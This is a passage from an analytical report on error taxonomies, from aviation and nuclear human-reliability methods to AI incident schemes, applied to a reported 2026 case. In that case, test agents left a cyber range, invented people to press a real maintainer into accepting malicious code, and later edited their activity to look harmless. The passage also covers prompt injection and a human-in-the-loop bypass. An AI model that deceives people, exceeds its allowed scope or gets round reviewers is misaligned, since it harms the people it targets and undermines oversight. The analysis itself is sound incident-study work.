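The upper levels also carry a risk, because a form with four levels encourages a rater to fill in all of them. Shappell and Wiegmann discuss an airliner that crashed into the Potomac River in January 1982 after the captain repeatedly dismissed the first officer's concern about the engine instruments. They suggest that whoever paired a domineering captain with a weak co-pilot may have been equally responsible, but acknowledge that the accident report did not specifically address pairing. The pairing is a reasonable lead for an investigator, but as a cause label it would have no better support than "pilot error".

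Raters also struggle to apply some of the categories consistently. In Ergai (2013), *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, five categories fell below the reliability threshold, including skill-based errors and decision errors. In O'Connor (2008), *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, aviators agreed more about which codes to reject than about which ones described the causes.

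### How an error looks and what produced it

The psychologist Erik Hollnagel separated an error's phenotype from its genotype, terms he borrowed from genetics. Reason's types combine the two. The phenotype is how the action visibly departed from what should have happened, and the genotype is whatever produced the departure.

Bolton (2017), in *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*, lists nine basic phenotypes from Hollnagel's 1993 work. Four of them show how a rater might code an agent's log:

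| Phenotype | Meaning | How it could apply to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Not performing an action | It did not ask for confirmation |
| Intrusion | Performing an unplanned action | It deleted files permanently, when the design called for moving them to a recycle bin |
| Premature start | Starting an action too early | It would apply if the agent had asked but deleted the files before the customer replied |
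| Repetition | Repeating the last action | It would apply if the agent had sent the same command twice |

The other five cover late starts, early and late finishes, and jumps forwards or backwards in the sequence. Raters can combine the basic phenotypes into larger ones, such as a reversal, in which two neighbouring steps are in the wrong order. An AI database would need to rename "intrusion", since security staff would read it as a break-in.

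Hollnagel built the distinction into CREAM, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method. *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)* divides causes into three groups: individual, technological and organisational. An analyst investigating an accident starts with the phenotype and works backwards, treating each cause as an effect that needs its own cause. The chains can cross between the three groups, and Hollnagel recounts in *CREAM* that they were hard enough to track that developers built software to do it.

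Like the WHO's separate fields, this arrangement suits failures whose cause is unclear. The storage company could enter "omission: confirmation" within an hour of the deletion, using only the log and its own standing instructions, and leave the genotype blank. With two such fields, the raters of the Swedish hospital reports could have added an explanation without replacing the symptom.

Phenotypes have practical uses before anyone knows the cause. Bolton notes that engineers have used them in monitors that detect errors, and have used Reason's types to redesign systems around the reasons people fail. An AI developer could likewise scan its logs and count every deletion made without a confirmation, which would be useful even if nobody knew why the model skipped that step.

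The method depends on having a plan to compare the action with. Bolton defines phenotypes as departures from a normative plan, meaning the steps that should have happened. The storage company had written down that the agent must ask before any deletion, so its failure to ask is easy to code. No one had written down which folders counted as old, so a rater who wants to say that the agent deleted the wrong files must first decide what the customer meant, which again requires judging intent. The same problem arises if the rater compares the action with the agent's own plan, which the log may not show.

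### Estimating how often people fail

Human reliability analysts also put numbers on error. One of the simplest methods is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985. The analyst chooses one of nine general task types, each with a nominal error rate, and then adjusts the rate for conditions that make errors more likely:

**Error probability = nominal rate × the product, over all conditions, of [(multiplier − 1) × assessed share + 1]**

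The multiplier is the largest factor by which a condition could raise the error rate. The assessed share is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how far the condition was present. If the share is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the rate stays the same, and if it is 1, the full multiplier applies.

Suppose a technician is doing a task with a nominal error rate of 0.02, or 2%, and is short of time. Time pressure has a multiplier of about 11. If the analyst judges that 40% of the maximum effect applies, the calculation is:

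0.02 × [(11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1] = 0.02 × 5 = 0.10

The technician would therefore fail about one time in ten. If colleagues were also interrupting, the analyst could add distraction, with a multiplier of up to 4. At a share of 0.5, that condition contributes a factor of 2.5 and raises the estimate to 0.25. With enough strong conditions, the formula gives results above 1, which analysts cap because a probability cannot exceed 1.

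Two analysts can use the same method, do the arithmetic correctly and still get different results, because the result depends heavily on the assessed share. A second analyst who put the time pressure at 0.8 would get 0.18 for the original task, almost twice the first analyst's figure.

The multipliers have uneven support. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, assessed about 25,000 papers and other sources and found 180 papers with usable error data. They judged 32 of HEART's 38 conditions fit for purpose, but some only because they found no new evidence to challenge the original figure. They revised the other six and added two conditions, distraction and time of day. The revised multiplier for having unnecessary people on a team is 1.2, up from 1.03. The only new evidence for it was a study in which people were more likely to fail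 a driving test when another candidate was in the car.

Bell and Williams argue that most of the open questions are about the size of each effect, and that the ranking of conditions is more secure. Time pressure, at about 11, appears to matter far more than boredom, at about 1.4. The ranking may be enough for an organisation deciding which condition to fix first, but showing that a failure happens less than once in a thousand attempts requires accurate numbers.

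*The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) summarises a project that tested HEART and other methods against real behaviour. Fourteen licensed crews worked through simulated nuclear accidents at a research reactor project in Halden, Norway, and teams of analysts predicted how the crews would perform without seeing the results. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* points out that earlier benchmarks had mostly compared methods with one another. Such comparisons can miss errors that the methods share.

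The teams' predictions differed considerably. Most methods had only one team, so it was hard to tell how much of the difference came from the method and how much from the people applying it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supported a second study in an American plant simulator to address the limitations of the first. Several teams used the same method in that study and still reached different answers. The findings and conclusions of the two studies were largely consistent.

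HEART estimates can differ between analysts because each analyst has to decide what kind of task it is, which conditions apply and how strongly before doing any arithmetic. An AI developer that adopted a similar formula would get the same spread, and the decimal places would make the estimates look more precise than they are.

### What carries over to AI failures

Many of the conditions in HEART concern the human body. Losing a night's sleep multiplies errors by 1.2, and people are about 2.4 times as error-prone at their worst time of day, around 3 am, as at their best. A language model doesn't sleep and has no worst time of day. Its nearest equivalent to fatigue may be a long session, since a model can become less accurate as the text it has to handle grows. But a new session removes the problem at once, and there is no basis for applying HEART's multipliers for tired people to a model.

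Workload also transfers imperfectly from people to AI agents. An overworked nurse divides limited attention among seven patients, but a company can give each of seven customers a separate copy of an agent. A single copy with too many instructions may well perform worse, but attributing this to "workload" would be a guess. Recording the number of instructions is safer because anyone can count them.

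Conditions that describe the task apply better to AI agents. An unfamiliar task, inconsistent procedures and a conflict between short-term and long-term objectives could plausibly cause trouble for an agent. Raters can use these conditions as a checklist of possible contributing factors, but they should not apply the multipliers.

Reason's explanation of why people err can also suggest possible causes for an investigator to test, but it can't establish them, because it is based on human attention and memory. Reason argues that when a situation leaves part of a task unspecified, the mind defaults to a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. An agent that reads "clear out the old project folders" and takes the most common meaning of "old" seems to do the same.

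The largest difference is that copies of one model tend to fail alike. Suppose two people check an agent's planned deletions and each misses 10% of the bad ones. If their misses are independent, both will miss 1% of bad deletions (0.10 × 0.10). If the checkers are instead two copies of the same model with the same instructions, and the first still misses 10% but the second misses 80% of those, both will miss 8% (0.10 × 0.80). The second check then reduces missed deletions only from 10% to 8%.

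Human checkers aren't fully independent either, since two colleagues may have had the same bad training, but reliability analysts have ways of adjusting for this. A company using copies of one model should assume that their failures are linked unless it has measured otherwise.

The same problem affects databases. HFACS analysts learn from counting accidents, and 300 accidents with different crews are 300 reasonably separate pieces of evidence. If 300 customers lose files to the same version of a model, they may all be reporting a single fault. An AI database should therefore record the model version and show how many versions and how many reports each cause label covers. An advantage of linked failures is that a successful repair reaches every copy.

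AI investigators can also rerun a failure many times. Accident investigators cannot put the same crew through the same conditions 200 times, and even the Halden simulator had only 14 crews. In the invented red-team finding, planting an instruction raised deletions from 1 in 200 runs to 14 in 200, a 14-fold increase. Because only one deletion occurred without the planted text, the true increase could be anywhere from about 2-fold to about 100-fold, but testers can narrow that range by running more trials.

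Testers can also check whether the effects of conditions multiply, as HEART analysts have to assume. Suppose that conflicting standing instructions alone raise the deletion rate from 0.5% to 2%, a factor of 4, and that a planted instruction alone raises it by a factor of 14. The formula then predicts deletions in 28% of runs with both conditions (0.5% × 4 × 14). If testers run that combination and find a rate of 9%, the developer should use 9% instead of the formula for that pair of conditions.

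Even a rate that holds for only one model version in one set-up is better evidence than an expert's estimate of how strongly a condition applied.

### Do error categories explain anything?

Several prominent safety researchers think that much of this classifying is misguided. Sidney Dekker argues in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?* that human error is a symptom of failure, not its cause, so an investigation should start from the error. He praises Fitts and Jones, who in 1947 tried to understand why pilots' errors had made sense in the circumstances. He extends his objection to human error "by any other name or by any other human", which covers both technical labels and moving the blame from a pilot to a manager.

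Saying that the imagined nurse forgot the drug because of a memory failure only describes the event twice, whereas saying that the nurse had been up all night adds a fact that an investigator can check separately. HFACS contains both kinds of statement, and its upper levels are as open to circular explanation as its lower ones. For example, "inadequate supervision" explains nothing if the only evidence for it is that an accident happened.

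In a disclaimer added to *CREAM* in 2012, Hollnagel calls his own method obsolete and describes "error" as "theoretically vacuous". He objects that CREAM concentrates on how actions fail, whereas he now thinks investigators should study how performance varies, including when things go well. He also objects that it singles out the humans, who are only one component of a larger system, and indirectly supports the idea that "error" is a real thing to be found.

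The critics disagree among themselves. Hollnagel contrasts this newer approach, Safety-II, with an older one, Safety-I, which he says is how engineers now try to prevent accidents. Leveson (2020) replies in *Safety III* that Safety-I has "very little or no resemblance" to what safety engineers do today or have done for at least 70 years. She also wants a systems approach, but does not accept that safety engineers ignored the system before Hollnagel. Her accident model, STAMP, treats an accident as a loss of control over a whole system, so a list of operator errors has little place in it.

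In their 2000 paper, Shappell and Wiegmann already grant part of Dekker's point. They write that attributing accidents solely to aircrew error is like telling patients they are "sick" without looking for the illness, because an investigator who stops at the unsafe act misses the causes behind it. They disagree with the critics about whether categories help. They argue that without a common framework, safety staff cannot aim measures at particular causes or find out whether the measures worked, and end up following fashions.

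This is a good argument for counting. An airline with 40 accounts of why pilots' actions made sense still has to decide what to spend money on, and it can't compare this year with last year unless someone has grouped the accounts. The argument is weaker as a case for using HFACS to explain any single accident. Shappell and Wiegmann themselves observe that investigators find most causes among unsafe acts because most investigations have looked there. A chart of those causes therefore partly shows where investigators looked.

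*State of science evolving perspectives on human error* suggests that the familiarity of the term "human error" may have helped human factors gain acceptance as a discipline, but that the term's simplicity may have had unintended consequences for safety and justice. "Model error" is just as simple and could have similar consequences in AI.

Phenotypes are less open to criticism in this dispute than the causal categories, because a phenotype such as "the agent did not ask for confirmation" describes a failure without claiming to explain it. Hollnagel's criticism that CREAM records only failures still applies, but a developer could address it by also counting the runs in which the agent correctly asked for confirmation.

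With AI systems, testers can sometimes check whether a causal label explains the event or only renames it. Suppose one rater attributes the missing confirmation to an "attention lapse", and another to the fact that the confirmation rule comes at the end of 40 pages of standing instructions. There is nothing testers can change to check the first label, but they can check the second by moving the rule to the first page and running the task several hundred times. If the agent skips the confirmation much less often, the position of the rule was a contributing factor in the tests and is a plausible one in the incident. If the rate stays the same, the rater should withdraw the label.

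## AI incident schemes tried on one case

Since 2023, researchers have published several schemes for classifying the causes of AI incidents. These schemes can record an action by the AI itself, which the hospital schemes could not do in the case of the deleted contracts. They still differ in what counts as a cause, as coding one real incident under each of them shows.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

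The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable AI models. In July 2026 it was running AI agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. Some of the agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

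AISI made 122 runs with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July, when security monitoring flagged unusual traffic and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

This was an incident because AISI had set out to measure hacking inside the range, and the test was not meant to involve deceiving strangers. As with red-team findings, AISI has the advantage of a record of every attempt, including the 112 runs in which it found nothing similar.

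According to AISI, the agent did all this to complete its task. It lists these contributing factors:

- The agent was persistent and kept trying routes that its operators had not intended.
- The task was hard. In a number of runs a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope.
- The agents had open internet access, and AISI had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran.
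- Nobody had specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access to something.

Raters can also choose how many factors to list. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* counts five possible factors in AISI's longer technical report, and its examples include the developers' cybersecurity safeguards, which AISI had switched off for the test. A rater who separated the hard task from the faulty prompt, and the open internet from the missing monitoring, would count seven.

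AISI adds that it cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a diagram from the technical report in which the agent appears to have picked the open-source project by mistake, thinking it was connected to the task. But according to the same diagram's summary of its reasoning, the agent timed a fake endorsement "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent may therefore have planned the deception carefully while misunderstanding whom it was deceiving.

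Outside experts attribute the incident to different causes. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell emphasises human decisions: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research studies scheming by AI, points to agents that repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the case with other recent ones and says the common failure was a lack of monitoring. All three could be right, but a form with a single field for "cause" could record only one of their explanations.

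Nearly everything known about the case comes from AISI, which also designed the test. That is a reason for caution, although AISI reports several of its own mistakes. In August it said it intended METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the case independently, and that the two were still working out the scope. Anthropic found biased reasoning and recklessness when it investigated its own separate incidents, but a rater cannot apply those labels to AISI's runs on that basis.

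### Incident, hazard or neither

The OECD's definition of an incident requires that the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly lead to one of the listed harms. Sidhu and colleagues note that the OECD uses the same definition in its common reporting framework, which it intends as a global benchmark. Because development, use and malfunction are alternatives, a rater doesn't have to decide whether Mythos 5 malfunctioned or did what AISI's set-up encouraged. Raters should easily agree on whether such a broad causal link exists, but their answer doesn't help anyone choose a repair.

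Harm is harder to judge. AISI found none, which would make the case a hazard, the OECD's term for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. But AISI also says that some actions had "a limited real-world effect" in contained circumstances. In an example from the diagram that Willison reproduces, a member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to it.

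*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for its 487 publicly disclosed events. It records harm as realised only when a real party experienced a consequence, and otherwise treats the event as a demonstration of what could happen. It still codes one research demonstration as realised, because attacker-controlled code had run on the machines of 16 people who had not consented. In AISI's case, the person chose to run the code and expected trouble, so "not realised" is probably the better label, but another rater could reasonably disagree.

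The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* (2026) lists software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as allegedly harmed, but its description records no identified real-world harm. A separate outcome field, like the WHO's, would let an editor list the people the agent targeted without implying that it harmed them.

### What the agent visibly did

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) derives 12 failure modes in the interaction between people and agents from 695 incidents in two public databases. It groups the modes by whether the breakdown happens during the interaction, once something has gone wrong, or over a longer time. Raters may give an incident several modes, and they also record whether the agent had low or high autonomy. The paper bases each mode on observable evidence in the source reports and keeps inferred intentions out of the definitions.

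At least three modes fit AISI's case:

- **Boundary violation** means that the agent did more than people understood they had delegated. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools.
- **Unclear agent role** covers people who don't know that they are dealing with an AI. The maintainer faced invented human identities.
- **Failure goes undetected** applies when nobody notices an error before it affects other people. AISI's staff learned of the behaviour on its fourth day.

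Autonomy was high, since the agents worked through many steps without anyone approving them.

Of the AI schemes, this one comes closest to recording phenotypes, the visible departures from what should have happened. A rater can apply all three labels without knowing why the agent acted as it did. But "boundary violation", like a phenotype, can only be identified by comparing the action with a standard, and AISI had not written its standard down. Its staff assumed that a model trained to behave well would not need to be told. A rater who uses the label therefore accepts AISI's account of what it had delegated to the agent.

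The case might not have qualified for Wang and colleagues' collection, which excluded research findings with no deployed system and cases in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm. AISI was testing a configuration that no customer could buy, but its agents were writing to real people. A rater would have to decide whether that counts as deployment before choosing a failure mode. Wang and colleagues took their data in June 2026, so they did not face this question.

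### Known and potential technical causes

The scheme in Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, is known as Goals, Methods, and Failures. They designed it for incidents that outsiders know only from public reports. The rater begins with what is easiest to establish and works towards what is hardest:

1. Label the system's goal, which the reports usually make plain.
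2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal and see which methods those systems used.
3. With that history and expert knowledge, label the likely methods, such as a type of neural network.
4. Use the goal, the methods and the earlier failures to label the technical causes.

The rater links each label to a passage in a report, explains the choice, and marks the label "known" if it is nearly certain or "potential" if the rater's certainty is only above average. The rater judges this from everything they have gathered, including earlier incidents and expert knowledge. In one of Pittaras and McGregor's examples, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The software's goal, translation, is obvious from the news stories. The rater infers "limited training data" from the difficulty of Arabic dialects and from earlier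 translation failures.

Pittaras and McGregor first tried the scheme on 41 incidents, and 51% of the labels were only "potential". Raters gave each incident an average of 1.2 goals but 3.8 technical causes. Showing this much uncertainty is a strength of the scheme. Its weakness is that raters consult earlier incidents, so a guess about one failure becomes part of the grounds for labelling the next. If raters had wrongly blamed the training data in several translation cases, looking up those cases would encourage them to blame it again.

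For AISI's case, a rater could record "solving a hacking challenge" as a known goal and "large language model" as a known method. The misconfigured prompt is a known fault, though only in some runs. Training that rewarded the model for finishing tasks by any route would be a "potential" fault at best. The rater would also find few precedents. The AI Incident Database's editors chose one similar incident, in which a Meta model exploited a weakness in another company's service during a test. The database's automatic text matching added an incident in which a robot killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant.

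The scheme covers technical causes, so AISI's own decisions have no obvious place in it. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and now admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The upper levels of HFACS, the aviation scheme, and the Eindhoven model's organisational codes would both cover that decision.

The framework of Ezell and colleagues covers more of AISI's list. The switched-off safeguards are a system factor because they belong to the scaffolding, the software that passes inputs to the model and handles its outputs. The hard challenge and the faulty prompt are contextual factors, as is the open internet access, which counts as excessive tool access. The missing prohibition could be classed under the developer's standing instructions, a system factor, or under the task. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps and advise analysts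 to use whichever category best helps them find a fix.

A rater can't classify the agent's cognitive error. The agent may have misunderstood its situation and taken the maintainer for a character in the exercise, or it may have known that the maintainer was real and wrongly decided to continue. A developer would fix these two errors differently, and AISI can't yet say which one occurred.

Ezell and colleagues had the same difficulty with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data using hidden text in an email. They recorded that Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's requests, or may have recognised them and complied. Recording both explanations is better than choosing one for neatness.

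They also list the evidence needed to identify each group of factors. Prompts, change logs and information about tools help identify system or contextual factors but are little help with cognitive errors. To identify cognitive errors, an investigator needs the model's recorded responses and actions and its reasoning traces, the text in which it works through a problem. Even a full trace may not be enough, because a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its behaviour. AISI has these records, but a rater working from a news story has almost no evidence of this kind.

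### Who acted, and whether it was on purpose

The best-known scheme that codes intent directly is the causal taxonomy in Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, from a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They built it to sort 1,612 descriptions of possible AI risks, and the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* now includes it for real incidents. A rater fills in three fields:

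| Field | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human, AI, other | Whose decision or action caused the risk |
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional, other | Whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal |
| Timing | Pre-deployment, post-deployment, other | Whether it occurred before or after the AI's deployment |

In AISI's case, a rater could classify the entity as AI because an agent contacted the maintainer, or as human if they agree with Mitchell that the decisive choices were to set the task, allow access to the open internet and disable the safeguards. The intent field doesn't specify whose intent counts. The outcome was intentional if the rater considers the agent, which expected its fake endorsements to help get the code accepted, but unintentional if they consider AISI, which did not expect this. The timing is also ambiguous because the agents were being tested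 but acted on the live internet.

One careful rater could therefore write "AI, intentional, post-deployment" and another "human, unintentional, pre-deployment" while agreeing on all the facts. Either could choose "other" instead, but in the entity field that value covers both a different kind of cause and an ambiguous one, so a reader can't tell which the rater meant. Slattery and colleagues coded intent as "other" for 31% of their risks. That does little harm in a list of things that might happen, since the available descriptions are often vague. With an actual incident, someone may still be able to find out what the record leaves unclear, so the label should show whether anyone has tried.

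Kumar and colleagues ask for something easier to establish, which is causal role. The field has four values: the agent acted, the AI was the target, a human acted on the AI's output, or the source only drew out a response. AISI's case is plainly "agent acted", and the rater can choose that value without deciding who was to blame. In a separate field for how the event came to light, "safety failure", the class for events that no adversary triggered, fits best, though a rater might argue for "research demonstration" because the agents were in a test.

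They also flag 113 of the 487 records as having a debatable causal role, and test how much these records affect the results. Among the records labelled "agent acted", 33% involved realised harm. When they reclassified the flagged records to make that share as low or as high as possible, it ranged from 27% to 42%. Any database that lets raters express doubt about a label could publish a range like this beside its totals.

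The catalogue's main limit is missing information. Sources did not mention what happened to the safety controls in 390 of the 487 records, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record. AISI's list of contributing factors supplies these facts. Kumar and colleagues at least record what a source leaves out as "unknown", and never take the omission as evidence that a control was absent.

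### Schemes made for tests

Red teams usually start from a list of what could go wrong. Microsoft's AI red team has a scheme of this kind for agents. According to Wang and colleagues, the team identified failure modes through threat modelling, which means working out in advance how a system might fail or be attacked, and classified them by their effect on safe operation. This lets testers look for failures that haven't happened yet.

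One of Microsoft's modes is human-in-the-loop bypass, in which an agent gets round a person who is supposed to approve its actions. This label fits AISI's case only loosely. The agent did try to get round a human reviewer, but the reviewer was a maintainer protecting the open-source project and had no part in supervising the agent. The label also identifies which defence was at risk but doesn't explain why the agent tried to get round it.

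A list of anticipated failures can have large gaps. Kumar and colleagues compared their catalogue with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. Every InjecAgent case includes an instruction planted by an attacker, whereas 92 of the catalogue's records are safety failures with no adversary. A red team that relied on InjecAgent would have tested how Mythos 5 responds to planted instructions, but not how far it goes to solve a difficult task.

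METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* bases its scheme on failures that have already occurred. It contains 44 cases, 18 of them from METR's own capability tests, and leaves out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. It scores each case for overreach and for deception on separate four-tier scales. A higher tier means that catching or stopping the agent would have taken more oversight, so the scores can help a company decide how closely to watch its agents.

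AISI's agent would score on both scales, since it acted outside the exercise and, when someone challenged it in public, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. But METR measures overreach by how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond its intended scope. If the agent believed that the open-source project was part of the challenge, it may not have known that it was out of bounds. AISI has left that question open, so a rater could put the case in a high tier or leave it out, depending on what they think the agent knew.

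The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy organisation, rates severity instead. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places the case at Level 2 on a scale for loss of control over AI, citing unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. The deception is well documented. "Unauthorised resource acquisition" is more doubtful, because AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and objected to how they used it. IST asks what the prompts said, since the wording would help separate the model's behaviour from constraints that people had specified badly.

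### The labels side by side

| Scheme | Likely labels for AISI's case | What the rater has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| OECD definition | Hazard | Whether the contained effects count as harm |
| Wang and colleagues | Boundary violation, unclear agent role, failure goes undetected; high autonomy | Whether an agent under test counts as deployed |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures | Misconfigured prompt (known, some runs); effect of training (potential) | What happened inside the model |
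| Ezell and colleagues | Safeguards off; hard task, faulty prompt, excessive tool access; error of understanding or decision | Whether the agent knew its targets were real |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI or human; intentional or unintentional; either timing | Whose decision and whose goal to code |
| Agent Incident Registry | Agent acted; safety failure; harm not realised | Whether running suspicious code in isolation is a consequence |
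| Microsoft's red-team scheme | Possibly human-in-the-loop bypass | Whether the maintainer was part of the agent's oversight |
| METR's scales | Overreach and deception | Whether the agent knew it was out of bounds |
| IST's scale | Level 2 | Whether using permitted internet access can be unauthorised acquisition |

Much of the disagreement in the table comes from definitions, and written rules could remove it. For example, a database's rules could specify that an agent with live internet access counts as deployed, or that the intent field always refers to whoever took the action. Only evidence from the runs can settle whether the agent knew its targets were real. Until AISI has that evidence, the labels that depend on the agent's knowledge should stay open.

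### One incident, ten runs or nineteen actions

The case also produces very different totals depending on what the rater counts. AISI's figures show that all but one of the affected runs involved Mythos 5:

| Unit | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Five other models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 | 19 |
| Runs with at least one | 9 of 43 (21%) | 1 of 35 (3%) | 0 of 44 | 10 of 122 (8%) |
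| Entries in the AI Incident Database | 1, shared | 1, shared | 0 | 1 |

People confused these units almost immediately. SAN's *What is 'Social Engineering?'* reported that 19 of the 122 tests involved unsanctioned action, which raises the share of tests from 8% to 16%. IST attributed "15 of 17" actions to Mythos 5, apparently because it mistook Mythos 5's 17 for the total and subtracted GPT-5.6 Sol's two. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the 122 runs contained more than 212,000 messages. Dividing the 19 actions by that figure would make the problem look tiny, at about one action per 11,000 messages.

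Actions are the hardest unit to count consistently, because someone has to decide where one ends and the next begins. The diagram Willison reproduces shows the agent emailing both maintainers and making five file transfers. A rater could count that as one attempt at persuasion or as at least seven actions. AISI says its 19 cases were not separate incidents and that most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

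Runs have a natural start and end, so raters will agree on how many there were. They are the right unit for estimating how often a failure happens, but only if they do not influence each other. In this case, some runs influenced later ones. An agent left public messages that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. The 10 affected runs are therefore not 10 independent failures, and a standard confidence interval would make the 8% look more precise than it is.

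All 122 runs had open internet access and disabled safeguards, so there is no comparison group for measuring how much either contributed to the unsanctioned actions. No unsanctioned action occurred in 112 of the runs, so those conditions were not enough by themselves to cause one.

The misconfigured prompt is different because it affected only some runs. AISI reports that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the fault was not necessary for the misbehaviour. To find out whether it made misbehaviour more likely, an investigator would compare the rates in misconfigured and correct runs. If Mythos 5 got more of the faulty prompts, part of the gap between the models' rates, 21% and 3%, could be due to the prompt.

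An editor recording incidents has to decide which events belong together. Kumar and colleagues give a whole campaign one record, however many artefacts it leaves, and they merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidates. Under their rules, AISI's case would probably be a single record. The AI Incident Database also has one record for it, with four reports attached. But in the statistics, a record like this counts the same as a record of one chatbot giving one customer a bad answer.

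*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that editors can group an event under an earlier one as a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems. An editor therefore needs to know the cause before deciding how many incidents there were. If GPT-5.6 Sol's one bad run came from a faulty prompt and Mythos 5's mostly did not, they would probably count as two incidents under this rule. The cause can be hard to establish. The paper gives the example of accidents involving the same model of self-driving car, where reports often lack the technical detail needed to distinguish causes.

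Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures as one of the field's open problems. Until someone settles it, a database can avoid the worst confusion by recording each action under its run and each run under its incident. Analysts can then calculate rates from runs and count causes by incident, and anyone who disagrees with the grouping can undo it.

Labels are another unit of counting. Wang and colleagues allow several failure modes per incident. The five modes in their first stage add up to 692 labels for 695 incidents, before the other seven modes are counted. A chart of these labels shows how often raters used each one, but the bars do not add up to the number of incidents.

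### A record form

No single scheme covers the case, but most have a part worth borrowing. The form below has separate rows for observed failure, contributing factors, origin and intent, and a column where the rater records their confidence in each entry.

The confidence marks are Pittaras and McGregor's "known" and "potential", with "undetermined" and "not yet examined" added. Each contributing factor needs two marks, one for whether it was present and one for how much it contributed. It is known that the internet was open, but its contribution is only potential, and a single mark could make the second claim look as certain as the first. Every entry should also name its source, which for this case is AISI unless the form says otherwise.

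| Field | Entry for AISI's case | Confidence | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and count | Incident during a test; 1 incident, 10 of 122 runs, 19 actions | Known | Agent Incident Registry's counting rules, with runs and actions added |
| Observed failure | An agent used invented identities to press a real maintainer to accept malicious code; related actions in other runs | Known | Hollnagel's phenotypes; Wang and colleagues' rule on observable evidence |
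| Outcome | No harm found; brief access to an outsider's isolated environment (diagram in Willison) | Known so far | WHO classification; the registry's test of realised harm |
| Contributing factors in the system and task | Persistence; safeguards off; open internet; hard task; no explicit prohibition; faulty prompt in some runs | Presence known; effect potential | Ezell and colleagues |
| Contributing factors in the organisation | No purpose-built monitoring; late review of the decision to allow internet access | Presence known; effect potential | Upper levels of HFACS |
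| Mitigating factors | The maintainer refused the code; an outsider isolated it before running it | Known | WHO classification |
| Origin | Mythos 5 in nine runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one, on tasks set by AISI | Who acted: known. Why: undetermined | The registry's causal role; MIT's entity field |
| Intent towards the act | The agent aimed to get the code accepted | Potential | MIT's intent field, tied to a named actor |
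| Intent towards the harm | Whether the agent aimed to harm real people | Undetermined | The same field, asked separately |

Splitting intent into two rows removes the contradiction the MIT scheme produced. A rater can accept that the agent meant to deceive a reviewer and still leave open whether it thought the reviewer existed. The origin row is less clear, because "Mythos 5" identifies the system that acted but not what prompted it to act. A rater might reasonably list AISI's task there as well.

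If METR or AISI later establishes what the agent believed, an editor should add the finding with its date and source and keep the old entry visible. The finding would change the intent rows and perhaps the origin. Whatever it shows, the agents had open internet access and no one watching them. AISI is already building tighter network controls and real-time monitoring.

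## Establishing where a failure came from

AISI knew whose agents had contacted the maintainer because it was running them, but the maintainer saw only a few persistent strangers. Most people who report an AI failure know about as little, and they may have to consider at least six origins. The table applies these origins to the storage company's deleted contracts.

| Candidate origin | Evidence that points to it | What could mislead a rater |
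|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | A planted instruction in a note, and an edit history that ties it to a stranger's account | The customer may have pasted the text in without reading it |
| User | The exact words of the request | A vague request may sit in the log beside the instruction the agent really followed |
| Deployer's configuration | A change record with the date on which an administrator widened the agent's rights | Wide rights make a deletion possible without starting it |
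| Developer's training | The same failure in reruns with clean notes and a clear request | New standing instructions from the deployer can produce the same pattern |
| Another agent | A message from a second agent shortly before the deletion | The second agent may only have passed on someone else's instruction |
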